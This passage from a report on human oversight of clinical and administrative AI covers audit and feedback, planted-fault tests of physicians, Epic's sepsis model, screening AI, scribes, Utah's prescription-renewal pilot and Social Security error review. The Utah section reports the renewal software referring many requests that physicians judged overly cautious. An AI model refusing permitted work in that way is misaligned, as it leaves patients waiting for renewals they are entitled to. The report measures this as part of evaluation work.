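Health services have long used a related method called *audit and feedback*. Someone measures a professional's practice, compares it with a standard, and shows them the result. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, a systematic review updated in 2026, includes 292 randomized trials, with evidence up to June 2020. In most trials, physicians received the feedback, and the most common targets were prescribing and ordering tests.

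In 177 trials that compared feedback with no feedback, researchers measured 558 outcomes, such as the share of patients who received a recommended treatment. The median improvement was 2.7 percentage points. A quarter of the outcomes improved by 8.6 points or more, and another quarter did not improve at all. The weighted average improvement was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). If physicians followed a guideline for 60 of every 100 patients, typical feedback would raise that to between 63 and 66. Cochrane rates this evidence as moderately certain, and 39% of the trials had a high risk of bias.

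Feedback tended to work better when it had these features:

- It covered an individual's own practice rather than a team's.
- It compared them with top performers or a benchmark. Comparison with the average colleague made no clear difference.
- It involved a local colleague whom they already knew.
- It was interactive, and came with help and a specific plan for improvement.
- It concerned something they had been doing badly.

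Most of these findings come from comparing one trial with another, so other differences between the trials could explain them. Trials that tested two kinds of feedback against each other do support comparing people with their peers and helping them act on the most important problems. Surprisingly, repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, perhaps because researchers repeat feedback mainly for habits that are hard to change.

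A dashboard has few of these features, because it reports on the model and not on the physician reading it. The calibration exercise gives each physician a personal result. A respected colleague could show a physician that 9 of her 20 ranges missed, that 7 of those were too low, and that the best-calibrated physician in the group starts from the last measured rate. The plan for the next round would be to try that. (The US disability agency gives its judges comparable feedback on their decisions.)

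The Cochrane figures are only a rough guide to what this would achieve, because the trials measured whether professionals followed practices they already knew were good, which is different from judging whether a model's error rate has changed.

### Introducing people to an AI's overall performance

Physicians can also learn about a model before they start overseeing it. In 2019, Carrie Cai and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists about an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know its general strengths and limitations from the start, much as they would learn the habits of a colleague they asked for second opinions. In 2023, Ángel Cabrera and colleagues tested giving people short descriptions of where an AI tended to fail at tasks such as spotting fake reviews. The descriptions could help people catch the AI's mistakes and rely on it where it was more accurate.

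Those studies used older systems and concerned decisions about single cases. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes the benefits of training overseers as inconsistent. Warning overseers before they start work is probably not enough, since the warning in the European Commission's experiment had no measurable effect on how much professionals relied on the discriminatory model.

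An introduction may be more useful for aggregate oversight, because it gives physicians something to check. If the vendor says the model catches 95% of urgent messages in Spanish, physicians can use that figure as their first prediction and compare it with the measured rate. They will need a new introduction whenever the vendor updates the model. Sterz and colleagues argue that overseers need to recognize a risk and know which action would reduce it, but don't need perfect knowledge of the system. The introduction should therefore also explain who can change the threshold and who can turn the model off.

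### Testing with planted faults

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to noticing an AI's errors. Psychologists developed the theory to study how people detect faint signals, such as a quiet tone. It separates two things that a simple score combines. *Sensitivity* is how well someone can tell faulty outputs from sound ones, and *response bias* is how readily they report a fault given the same evidence. The theory applies to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, but someone first has to choose a standard of fairness. In the clinics, that standard is the 5% limit for each language group.

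To test a physician, the clinics could prepare 60 simulated dashboards. Twenty contain a planted fault, such as a drop in recall for one language. The other 40 come from a simulated model that meets the intended pattern, so a few look bad by chance. The physician marks each one "investigate" or "no action".

Suppose physician A finds 16 of the 20 faults (80%) and raises 6 false alarms on the 40 clean displays (15%). The usual measure of sensitivity is *d′* ("d-prime"):

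d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.15) ≈ 0.84 − (−1.04) ≈ 1.9

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who guesses has a d′ of about 0. Response bias, *c*, is the average of the same two *z* values with the sign reversed, which is about 0.1 for physician A. A positive *c* means a person is reluctant to report faults, and a negative *c* means the person reports them readily.

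| Physician | Faults found, of 20 | False alarms, of 40 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 6 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 19 | 20 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| C | 10 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Physician B finds the most faults, but only by reporting 39 of the 60 displays, and needs more practice at recognizing chance patterns. Physician C is about as sensitive as A but waits for much stronger evidence, and so misses half of the faults. C should be told that the clinics want reports of weaker suspicions. With only 60 displays, these scores are imprecise. Physician A's true d′ could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 2.7, so the test can't show which of the three is most sensitive.

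### Choosing the faults

Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) used a similar test in *On Bias in Detecting Bias* to study how people detect gender discrimination. Participants learned a rule for which employees deserved a raise. They then saw each employee's name, picture and performance scores, along with the decision of a panel of supervisors, and flagged decisions that might be biased.

Participants' expectations affected their response bias, making them readier to suspect discrimination when a decision fit their picture of it, such as a woman being denied a raise. The harm done by a decision also had a large effect on response bias and a small one on sensitivity. Participants were judging single decisions they believed people had made, so the results may not apply to patterns of AI outputs. But a physician who has heard about the missed Spanish messages could easily become too quick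 to report that fault and too slow to report others. The clinics should plant some faults where nobody expects them, such as in messages from English speakers. They should also include clean displays in which Spanish speakers do slightly worse by chance.

The amount of data on each display matters even more. Suppose the planted fault raises the miss rate for Spanish speakers from 5% to 15%. If each display covers one week, with 20 urgent messages, a sensible rule is to report a fault when there are three or more misses. That rule would catch only 60% of the faults, with 8% false alarms, for a d′ of about 1.7, so a physician who scored 1.9 would have been lucky. If each display covers ten weeks, with 200 urgent messages, reporting a fault when there are 18 or more misses would catch about 99% of the faults with about 1% false alarms, so 1.9 would be a poor score.

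### A pass mark that could be defended

Langer and colleagues warned in 2025 that without concrete, testable standards, almost any form of human oversight could count as compliant. The clinics would have to justify their own pass mark, and they could start by considering the consequences of each kind of mistake.

Suppose the physicians review the dashboard once a month, and a fault causes the model to miss two more urgent messages a week. The clinics consider each miss as bad as 50 false alarms, so overlooking the fault for four weeks is as bad as 400. A needless investigation takes about an hour, in which a nurse could read 60 messages, so it is as bad as 60 false alarms. If *p* is the probability that a suspected fault is real, investigating is worthwhile when 400*p* > 60(1 − *p*), or *p* is above about 13%. The threshold would be somewhat higher if a physician's hour costs more than a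 nurse's. Physicians should therefore report a suspicion even when it is probably wrong, and the pass mark should allow them a fair number of false alarms.

For displays that cover ten weeks, the clinics could defend these requirements:

- The physician finds at least 17 of the 20 planted faults. Someone who could really find only 60% of such faults would reach 17 less than 2% of the time, but would reach 16 about 5% of the time.
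- The physician raises no more than 10 false alarms on the 40 clean displays. At that rate, monthly reviews would lead to about three needless investigations a year.
- The physician notices every breach of the "never" rule, which takes no statistics.
- The physician finds faults that the control-chart rules miss when software applies them to the same displays.

Physician A would narrowly fail the first requirement and could try again with new displays. The last requirement matters because software can compare a count with a limit more reliably than a person can. If the physician adds nothing to the automatic alarms, the clinics don't need a physician for that part of the work. Some of the planted faults should therefore take medical knowledge to find, such as the model repeatedly missing the regional word for fainting in a set of example messages.

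Passing the test is weaker evidence about everyday work, where faults are much rarer than the test's one display in three. Suppose 5 of every 100 monthly reviews involve a real fault. At the same rates as in the test, physician A would report 4 of them and raise false alarms in 14 of the 95 clean reviews. After those false alarms, the physician might demand stronger evidence before reporting a fault. The clinics could check for this by occasionally planting a fault in a routine review and revealing it before anyone contacts the vendor or changes the model.

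Langer and colleagues leave open how often to repeat such tests, and whether to repeat them after every update or change of staff. Retesting once a year and after any major change to the dashboard would be a reasonable start. Gaube and colleagues write that relying on AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it, so the physicians should keep labeling some messages without seeing the model's answer.

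### The missing experiment

None of the studies described here trained domain experts to judge a pattern of AI outputs and then tested them on known faults. Kudrna and colleagues counted charts, the tournaments scored forecasts of world events, and Jakob and colleagues tested judgments about individual pay decisions. Gaube and colleagues list methods for evaluating human oversight among the field's open problems.

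A direct experiment could be small. Researchers could randomly assign physicians to take the course or not, give both groups the same 60 displays, and run the control-chart rules on those displays for comparison. If the course raised the share of faults found from 60% to 80%, 10 to 15 physicians in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference, provided their skill didn't vary too much. A second test six months later would show whether the trained physicians had kept what they learned.

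## Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals have not run that experiment, but a few have measured an AI system across thousands of patients and then changed it or switched it off. Many more have published monitoring plans, which are easy to mistake for results.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

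In 2021 Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues published an outside test on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, who had 38,455 hospital stays between them. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, their figures work out like this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

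The model detected 33% of sepsis cases and raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays. About seven of every eight alerts were false. Only 183 alerts were for patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated promptly, the patients an alert could have helped most.

Epic's own documents gave the model an *AUROC* of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. The AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, and guessing gives 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside tests, so at its worst the model did no better than guessing.

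A doctor treating a patient for sepsis would have had trouble noticing any of this, having little reason to check whether the software had failed to alert. Researchers found the 1,709 misses only by matching every hospital stay with its outcome.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. To make the systems comparable, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The share of patients flagged and the last column below follow from their figures:

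| Health system | Threshold score | Patients flagged | Flags that were right | Sepsis cases with no usable score | Recall if those count as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 19% | 13% | 30% | 42% |
| Oregon | 29 | 15% | 26% | 15% | 51% |
| Emory | 37 | 8% | 25% | 10% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 5% | 20% | 20% | 48% |

The new version was better everywhere. At the same recall, only 7% to 14% of the old version's flags were correct. But a hospital in Michigan that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would catch far fewer than 60% of its cases, and nobody there would know without testing the threshold on local cases.

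The last two columns matter because the second version gives unreliable scores in a patient's first hour if a blood count isn't back yet. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. That is reasonable for judging the scores, and clinicians may well have recognized many of those patients immediately. But a hospital that wants to know what share of its sepsis patients the software can warn about has to include them in the denominator.

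Alerts remain a burden. Wong and colleagues calculate that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would cut the total but wouldn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. The study also wasn't designed to show whether the new version saves lives.

The outside tests probably contributed to the redesign, since the second version addresses several of the faults researchers had identified. Even so, four years after the 2021 paper, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the first version, compared with 95 using the second.

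### A hospital that switched its model off

Michigan acted faster during the pandemic. In April 2020 the hospital's clinical AI committee turned off the sepsis alerts, as Samuel Finlayson and colleagues described in a 2021 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. COVID-19 had changed the mix of patients in the hospital, and the model could no longer reliably distinguish bacterial sepsis from other fevers.

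In a later analysis of 24 hospitals, including Michigan's, the share of patients who set off a sepsis alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% around the time the hospitals canceled elective surgery. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

The alert rate alone could not have shown whether the model was failing, because patients who stay in a hospital that has canceled routine operations are sicker than usual, and some of the extra alerts may have been right. Clinicians were needed to recognize that a new virus was causing the fevers and fast breathing that the model treated as signs of sepsis. This is one of the clearest published cases of people with medical knowledge responding to a change in a model's pattern of outputs, and they had the authority to stop the model. There is no estimate of how many patients the decision helped or harmed.

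### How many hospitals look

Paige Nong and colleagues analyzed a 2023 survey of American hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had evaluated a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. A single evaluation is much less than continuous monitoring, so the share of hospitals that monitored their models continuously could be no higher than these figures.

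*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) summarizes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. None of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch, although nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing. The article doesn't name the review or its researchers, so readers can't check how the researchers chose the studies or what they counted as a formal mechanism.

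The article concludes that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live", which goes further than its evidence. The finding is more informative about what researchers publish than about hospital practice, because a paper on a model's accuracy may not mention the hospital's monitoring committee. The sample is also too small to support the conclusion. Even if the 12 studies were a random sample of all deployments, finding oversight in none of them would be compatible with a true share as high as 22%.

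Hospitals have limited guidance on monitoring clinical AI. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* reviewed 39 sources, of which a third were opinion papers or narrative reviews and another third were simulations. The review found one guideline, which offered little help with choosing measures or statistical methods.

### Breast screening

Breast-screening programs had an answer to the question of what to measure long before they used AI. They X-ray large numbers of mostly healthy women and count how many they call back for more tests, how many cancers they find, and how many *interval cancers* appear between one screening and the next. (Screening staff call the first of these the recall rate. It has nothing to do with recall in the sense of the share of cases caught, so "callback rate" is clearer.)

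Three features make screening unusually suitable for aggregate oversight:

- **Volume.** A program that screens 100,000 women a year and usually finds 600 cancers would expect chance to move that count by about 24 in a typical year. A fall to 500 would be unmistakable. A single radiologist who reads 5,000 of the X-rays expects 30 cancers, and a fall to 25 would mean very little.
- **Known outcomes.** Biopsies show within weeks whether a callback found cancer. Cancer registries later identify women whose cancer appeared after a normal result.
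- **Agreed indicators.** For women returning for another round, European guidelines from 2006 call a callback rate below 5% acceptable and one below 3% desirable.

US regulations require audit and feedback in mammography. Every facility must designate a physician who reviews its outcome figures at least once a year, tells colleagues their own results alongside the facility's, and documents any follow-up.

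Researchers have used the same indicators to judge AI. In the Swedish MASAI trial, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their X-rays read either by two radiologists, the standard practice, or with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each X-ray, and only those with high scores went to two radiologists. The researchers set a minimum acceptable detection rate in advance and checked the results against it after about 80,000 women, before continuing to full enrollment.

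In Germany, Nora Eisemann and colleagues followed 463,094 women at 12 screening sites where radiologists chose whether to use AI. Andreas Lauritzen and colleagues compared 118,997 screenings from the year before and the year after Denmark's Capital Region introduced AI.

| Program | Cancers found per 1,000, with AI | Without AI | Callback rate, with AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 6.4 | 5.0 | 2.1% | 1.9% |
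| Germany | 6.7 | 5.7 | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| Denmark | 8.2 | 7.0 | 2.5% | 3.1% |

All three studies found more cancers with AI, and callbacks stayed about the same or fell. The Swedish result is the most reliable because of the random assignment. German radiologists may have used AI on different kinds of X-rays from those they read without it, although the researchers adjusted for this. In Denmark, something besides the AI may have changed between the two years. AI also reduced the radiologists' reading by 44% in Sweden and by about a third in Denmark.

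Finding more cancers isn't always good, because some would never have caused harm. Interval cancers are a better test of what the radiologists missed, but they take years to appear. The MASAI researchers reported their first detection rates in 2023 and their interval cancer rates only in 2026. The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that chance could explain. The trial's main question was whether the AI-supported method was meaningfully worse, and these results were enough to show that it was not.

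At first, the Danish program had one radiologist read X-rays that the AI scored 5 or lower, and two read the rest. In May 2022 it raised that limit to 7 so that more women's X-rays went to one reader. Lauritzen and colleagues' comparison covers both settings together, so it can't show the effect of the change.

Aggregate figures can also reveal faults that start outside the AI. In 2023 Clarisse de Vries and colleagues tested a commercial AI tool on past X-rays from 55,916 women screened in northeast Scotland. The share of women it would have called back rose noticeably after a software update to the X-ray machines, although the AI itself had not changed. Each image would have looked normal to a radiologist. The researchers had to set a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software.

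These studies give good evidence that AI can help radiologists find cancer, but they don't test whether watching the rates helps a program catch an AI system that has started to fail. The strongest trial evidence that watching rates benefits patients still comes from SHEWHART, a surgery trial that involved no AI.

Most hospital AI is harder to check than screening AI. A sepsis alert can prompt treatment that prevents the predicted outcome, so a correct alert can look like a false alarm. Doctors also disagree about which patients have sepsis. A small hospital may see too few cases of a condition to learn much from its own data, which is the main argument for pooling data across hospitals.

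### Registries and reports from many hospitals

The American College of Radiology, the professional body for US radiologists, runs a registry called Assess-AI, to which participating sites submit the AI's results together with information from radiologists' reports. The registry shows each site how often the two agree, how that changes over time, and how the site compares with others. In 2024 the college started a related recognition program, ARCH-AI, for which it expects sites to have a governance group, keep a list of their AI tools, test them locally and monitor them afterward.

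Agreement between the AI and the radiologist is a weak substitute for accuracy, though it is convenient because sites already have both results. Like overall accuracy, agreement looks high when a condition is rare. If few head scans show bleeding, software that never reports it will still match most radiologists' reports. A radiologist who sees the AI's answer before writing the report may also repeat its mistake, and the shared error would then count as a success in the registry. Sites could address the first problem by reporting agreement separately for scans with and without bleeding. To address the second, they would need some radiologists to read a random sample of scans without the AI.

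The registry could detect a fault that appears at many hospitals after the same software update, which no single hospital could easily do. So far, the case for it is based mostly on its design rather than on published examples of tools that sites fixed or withdrew.

ECRI, a nonprofit that investigates the safety of medical devices, is at an earlier stage. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced on November 18 that the US Food and Drug Administration had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI is looking for hospitals to help develop the evaluation. Schabacker gave no timetable or budget and named no hospitals.

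ECRI has also begun to receive reports of AI problems through its existing network for reporting device problems. These reports are useful for finding new kinds of failure, but like patients' complaints, they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

Schabacker also questioned how much protection hospitals get from requiring a person to glance at an X-ray, since the requirement doesn't show how often reviewers catch serious errors. He advised hospitals to decide who has the authority to intervene before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management separates this authority into three decisions that may belong to different people: overriding the device immediately, suspending it across a unit, and declaring it safe to use again. Hospitals often plan for immediate overrides but forget to plan for returning the device to use.

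### AI that writes notes

AI scribes listen to a medical visit and draft the doctor's note. They are harder to monitor than a sepsis model because a note has no single right answer and can fail in many ways. The usual safeguard is case-by-case review, in which the doctor reads and corrects each draft.

The Permanente Medical Group, a large physicians' group in California, introduced an AI scribe in late 2023. Within ten weeks, 3,442 physicians had used it in 303,266 visits. In an early quality check, reviewers gave 35 of its transcripts an average of 48 points out of 50. The group also described mistakes. In one, a doctor mentioned problems with a patient's hands, feet and mouth, and the software recorded a diagnosis of hand, foot and mouth disease.

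A sample of 35 can show that typical output is good, but not that serious errors are rare. Even if reviewers had found no serious errors in the sample, the true rate could have been as high as 8%, or about 25,000 of those visits.

In a later randomized trial at UCLA, 238 physicians used one of two AI scribes or neither. One scribe reduced time spent on notes by about 10% compared with the control group. Physicians said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", most often omissions or wrong pronouns, and they reported one mild safety event. These reports include only the errors that physicians noticed, and omissions are particularly easy to overlook because the doctor has to remember something that isn't on the page.

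Hospitals could get a better estimate by having clinicians compare a random sample of notes with recordings of the visits, if the patients consent. They could also track how much doctors edit the drafts, though a fall in editing would be as ambiguous as a fall in the override rate. Ko (2026) recommends controls for generative tools, such as traceable sources, version management and human verification. It illustrates them with applications for dialysis but doesn't test whether they reduce errors.

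Penda Health and OpenAI studied a language model at 15 clinics in Nairobi. The model reviews a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a red warning if it detects a serious problem. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved. When it saw early on that clinicians were leaving many warnings unresolved, it gave them coaching and feedback on their own rates. The share then fell from about 35% to 20% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed near 40% among clinicians who could not see the warnings.

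Physicians reviewed a random sample of 5,666 of the study's nearly 40,000 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients did not report significantly better outcomes. The study can't separate the effect of the monitoring from the effect of the tool, and the falling share of red warnings partly measures how well clinicians learned to avoid triggering them. But Penda's managers did decide that a rate was too high and change how people worked.

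### Utah's prescription renewals

A pilot in Utah is designed to move from case-level to aggregate oversight in stages. Since January 2026, Utah has allowed software from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) covers renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for medicines that a licensed clinician has already prescribed, and excludes controlled substances. It sets out three phases:

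1. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal afterward.
3. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month, along with a quarterly analysis of the cases that the software referred to a physician.

Later accounts of the plan differ. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) puts the first limit at 250 requests for each group of medicines, which would mean many more early reviews. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample, which would mean far fewer later reviews. The agreement allows the state to approve changes in writing, so the plan may have changed since January.

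Doctronic must send the state a monthly report on how many renewals the software accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed with it, and any complaints. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that a board of five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversaw the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state kept the pilot running and later set up a joint working group with the licensing board.

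TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a physician, who considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, that comes to:

| | Physician would renew | Physician wanted more information or agreed with the referral | Total |
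|---|---|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Software referred to a physician | 87 | 193 | 280 |

The referrals are meant to catch requests that shouldn't go through automatically. The first physician judged that there were 258 of these, and the software caught 193. Its recall was therefore about 75%, which is less reassuring than its 91% precision.

The company prefers a figure of 97%, which is the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians approved. The second physician reviewed a case only when the first wanted more information. Counted this way, there are about 22 bad recommendations per 1,000 requests instead of 65, and recall rises to about 90%. But the second review could only improve the score, because no second physician reviewed the 655 renewals that the first had approved. A fairer check would also send a random sample of those to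 a second physician.

The physicians also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information that the software had gathered. Some of the listed medicines require blood tests for safe use. An article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, cited by Nonalgorithmic, notes that public documents don't show whether the software can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. If a patient wrongly says that a blood test was normal, the software and the reviewing physician could make the same mistake, which would raise the agreement rate. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to require access to patients' existing health records.

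About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents and did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. By September, patients had made 2,317 requests, and the software had completed fewer than 600 of them, according to state data obtained by journalists and summarized by Nonalgorithmic. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the results for the state. In 13 of the renewals reviewed, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the software and there were safety concerns. A rate can't be calculated without the number of renewals reviewed.

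Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, so there are no results yet from reviewing only a sample. The planned sample may also be too small. At the pace of the first nine months, the software would complete fewer than 70 renewals a month, and physicians checking 10% would read about 80 in a year. Even if they found no errors, the true error rate could be nearly 4%. With 250 early reviews and no errors, that upper limit would be 1.2%. The state could avoid too small a sample by requiring a minimum number of reviews each month instead of a percentage.

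The main change under discussion would make the software less cautious. Doctronic's co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune it to approve more renewals, given how many referrals the physicians thought unnecessary. The state had already written in its May data sheet that it welcomed caution in a new system and wasn't "rushing" to reduce it. Under the agreement's safety plan, the pilot moves from one phase to the next after a set number of patients. The plan lists how often the software agrees with physicians as a benchmark to track in every phase, but sets no minimum.

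## Evidence from courts and benefits tribunals

Benefits agencies were reviewing human judges' decisions in bulk long before they had any AI to oversee. The Social Security Administration and the Board of Veterans' Appeals both employ judges who rule on disability claims and lawyers who look for errors across thousands of those rulings. Errors seemed to fall at Social Security. At the Board, random selection let researchers measure what nearly 15 years of review had achieved, and they found no appreciable effect.

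People who lose can appeal, but appeals correct one case at a time. Daniel Ho and David Marcus studied the Board's program, and Gerald Ray helped build Social Security's. In *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (The Regulatory Review, 2022), they explain that if an agency makes mistakes on a large scale, claimants' haphazard appeals will leave many of them undetected.

### Counting errors at Social Security

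The Social Security Administration has about 1,500 administrative law judges, who hear appeals from people the agency has denied disability benefits. A claimant who loses can go to the agency's Appeals Council, which may *remand* the case (send it back for a new decision). After that, the claimant can sue in federal court.

Council members had noticed for years that judges kept making the same mistakes, according to Ray and Lubbers (2015), in *A Government Success Story*. Remanding the cases didn't stop the mistakes. The Council had no data on them either, so its members had only anecdotes with which to argue for better training or clearer rules. From 2008 the Council built a system for counting errors:

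1. Members mapped the agency's rules onto a decision tree with about 2,000 possible outcomes. The tree didn't tell judges what to conclude. It set out the questions a judge had to consider on the way to each conclusion, so a reviewer could see when a judge had skipped one.
2. They wrote more than 500 questions for reviewers, based on the tree. A lawyer or paralegal answers only the ones that apply to a case, and software stores the answers. By 2012 the Council could distinguish 170 types of error.
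3. A new Division of Quality began to draw random samples, which ranged from 3,692 cases in 2011 to 7,074 in 2012.
4. When the data revealed an anomaly, the division ran a *focused review*. Lawyers looked at 60 or more of the cases involved, read some of them in depth, agreed on what had gone wrong and reported to senior managers.

The random samples were large enough to measure error rates for a region, but even the largest contained fewer than five cases per judge, too few to show much about an individual. A focused review of 60 cases from one judge can reveal a habit, though only roughly. If 12 of the 60 contained an error, the judge's underlying error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 32%.

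The Council also used heat maps, grids that mark high values with darker colors. Suppose each row is a type of error and each column is a judge. A single dark square suggests that one judge has misunderstood a rule and needs training. An entirely dark row suggests that the rule itself is unclear. The Council used such patterns to find policies that needed rewriting.

Judges could see their own figures in a tool called "How MI Doing?" (MI stands for management information). It shows judges how they compare with their office, their region and the country, and gives the reasons for any remands. The Council began attaching a short training module to each common reason, so that a judge who kept making one kind of mistake could study just that topic.

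Before 2010 the Council mostly saw cases that claimants had appealed. Claimants who win seldom appeal, so wrongly approved claims rarely came to light. The random samples fixed this, just as an elusion test finds documents a search has missed. But they consisted mainly of approvals, and in 2015 the Council still only hoped to sample denials that nobody had appealed. *Social Security Disability* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the division's random reviews still left out denials. Another office did sample them, but it reviewed only 600 cases in 2015 and none in the next two years. Wrong denials therefore still came to light mostly through appeals.

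Overseers of an AI system could copy most of this method. Physicians in the clinics could answer a fixed set of questions about every missed message, such as whether the symptom came in the last line or whether the patient used a regional word. A heat map of the answers by language would show whether a fault occurred only in Spanish. But the clinics couldn't copy the comparison between judges if they use only one model. Each of the 1,500 judges serves as a benchmark for the others, and comparing a single model's outputs with each other would not reveal a mistake it always makes. The clinics would have to compare the model with their written limits or run a second model on the same messages.

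Social Security has since developed software that checks draft decisions for more than 30 types of possible error before judges issue them. The agency can now screen every decision rather than a few thousand. However, such software looks for kinds of error that reviewers have already identified, so the agency still needs random samples to find new ones. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises others on procedure, recommends in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021) that such tools support human reviewers' judgment and not displace it.

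### Fewer remands, for uncertain reasons

Ray and Lubbers report these results, among others:

| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council remands, as a share of all cases it disposed of | 21.8% | 21.2% | 18.6% | 17.1% | 14.3% |
| Court cases filed, as a share of Council decisions open to challenge | 16.2% | 15.1% | 13.0% | 13.7% | 14.0% |
| Court remands, as a share of new court cases | 49.5% | 43.7% | 40.4% | 37.2% | 47.4% |

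The share of its caseload that the Council sent back was a third lower in 2014 than in 2010, as one would expect if judges were making fewer mistakes. But the program covered the whole country at once, so there was no comparison group. Ray had also played a central role in the work he was describing.

The number of requests for review the Council handled per employee also rose, from about 100 in 2011 to 146 in 2013. Better software and training could explain the increase, but reviewers who spend less time on each case may also find fewer errors. A falling remand rate could therefore mean either that there are fewer errors or that reviewers are missing more of them, and a falling override rate is ambiguous in the same way.

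Federal courts provide a more independent check, and their figures are less encouraging. Multiplying the last two rows of the table gives the number of court remands per 100 Council decisions open to challenge. That number fell from 8.0 in 2010 to 5.1 in 2013, then rose to 6.7 in 2014, reversing slightly more than half of the improvement. Timing may explain some of this movement, because the published rate divides a year's remands by the cases filed that year, and many of the remands come from cases filed in earlier years.

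SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges from Our February 2012 Report* (2017) follows up on the 12 judges who had approved the largest share of claims in 2010 (over 96%) and the 12 who had approved the smallest (about 25% or less). SSA had done focused reviews of 10 of these 24 judges. By 2016, 7 of those 10 had left the agency or were no longer at either extreme.

Of the other 14, nine had also left or moved away from the extremes, and a tenth had become a staff attorney, so this is weaker evidence of success than it first appears. Some of the movement away from the extremes is probably regression toward the mean. One judge's approval rate fell from 96% to 76% after two focused reviews and a course of training, but the national average fell from 67% to 55% over the same period.

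GAO estimated that the chance of approval for a typical claim could differ by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge. The gap narrowed by 5 points between 2007 and 2015. Officials credited their quality reviews and training, but the agency had never systematically evaluated the reviews. It also didn't track how many judges used "How MI Doing?". The tool's main measure of quality, the share of a judge's appealed decisions that the Council left unchanged, covered less than a quarter of the cases judges disposed of.

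The reviews were also expensive and easy to cut. The Division of Quality spent about $5.8 million in 2016 and reviewed about 7,700 cases, or roughly $750 each. That year the agency curtailed two of its five kinds of review because it needed the staff to get decisions out. Hospitals and clinics that oversee an AI system can expect the same pressure to cut reviews whenever the physicians who read samples are needed for patients.

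### Fifteen years of review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

Veterans who disagree with a decision on their benefits can appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, and from there to the US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. In 1998 the Board set up a program to catch errors before its decisions went out. Software picked drafts at random, and full-time staff attorneys checked them and wrote a memo about any legal error they found so that the judge could correct it.

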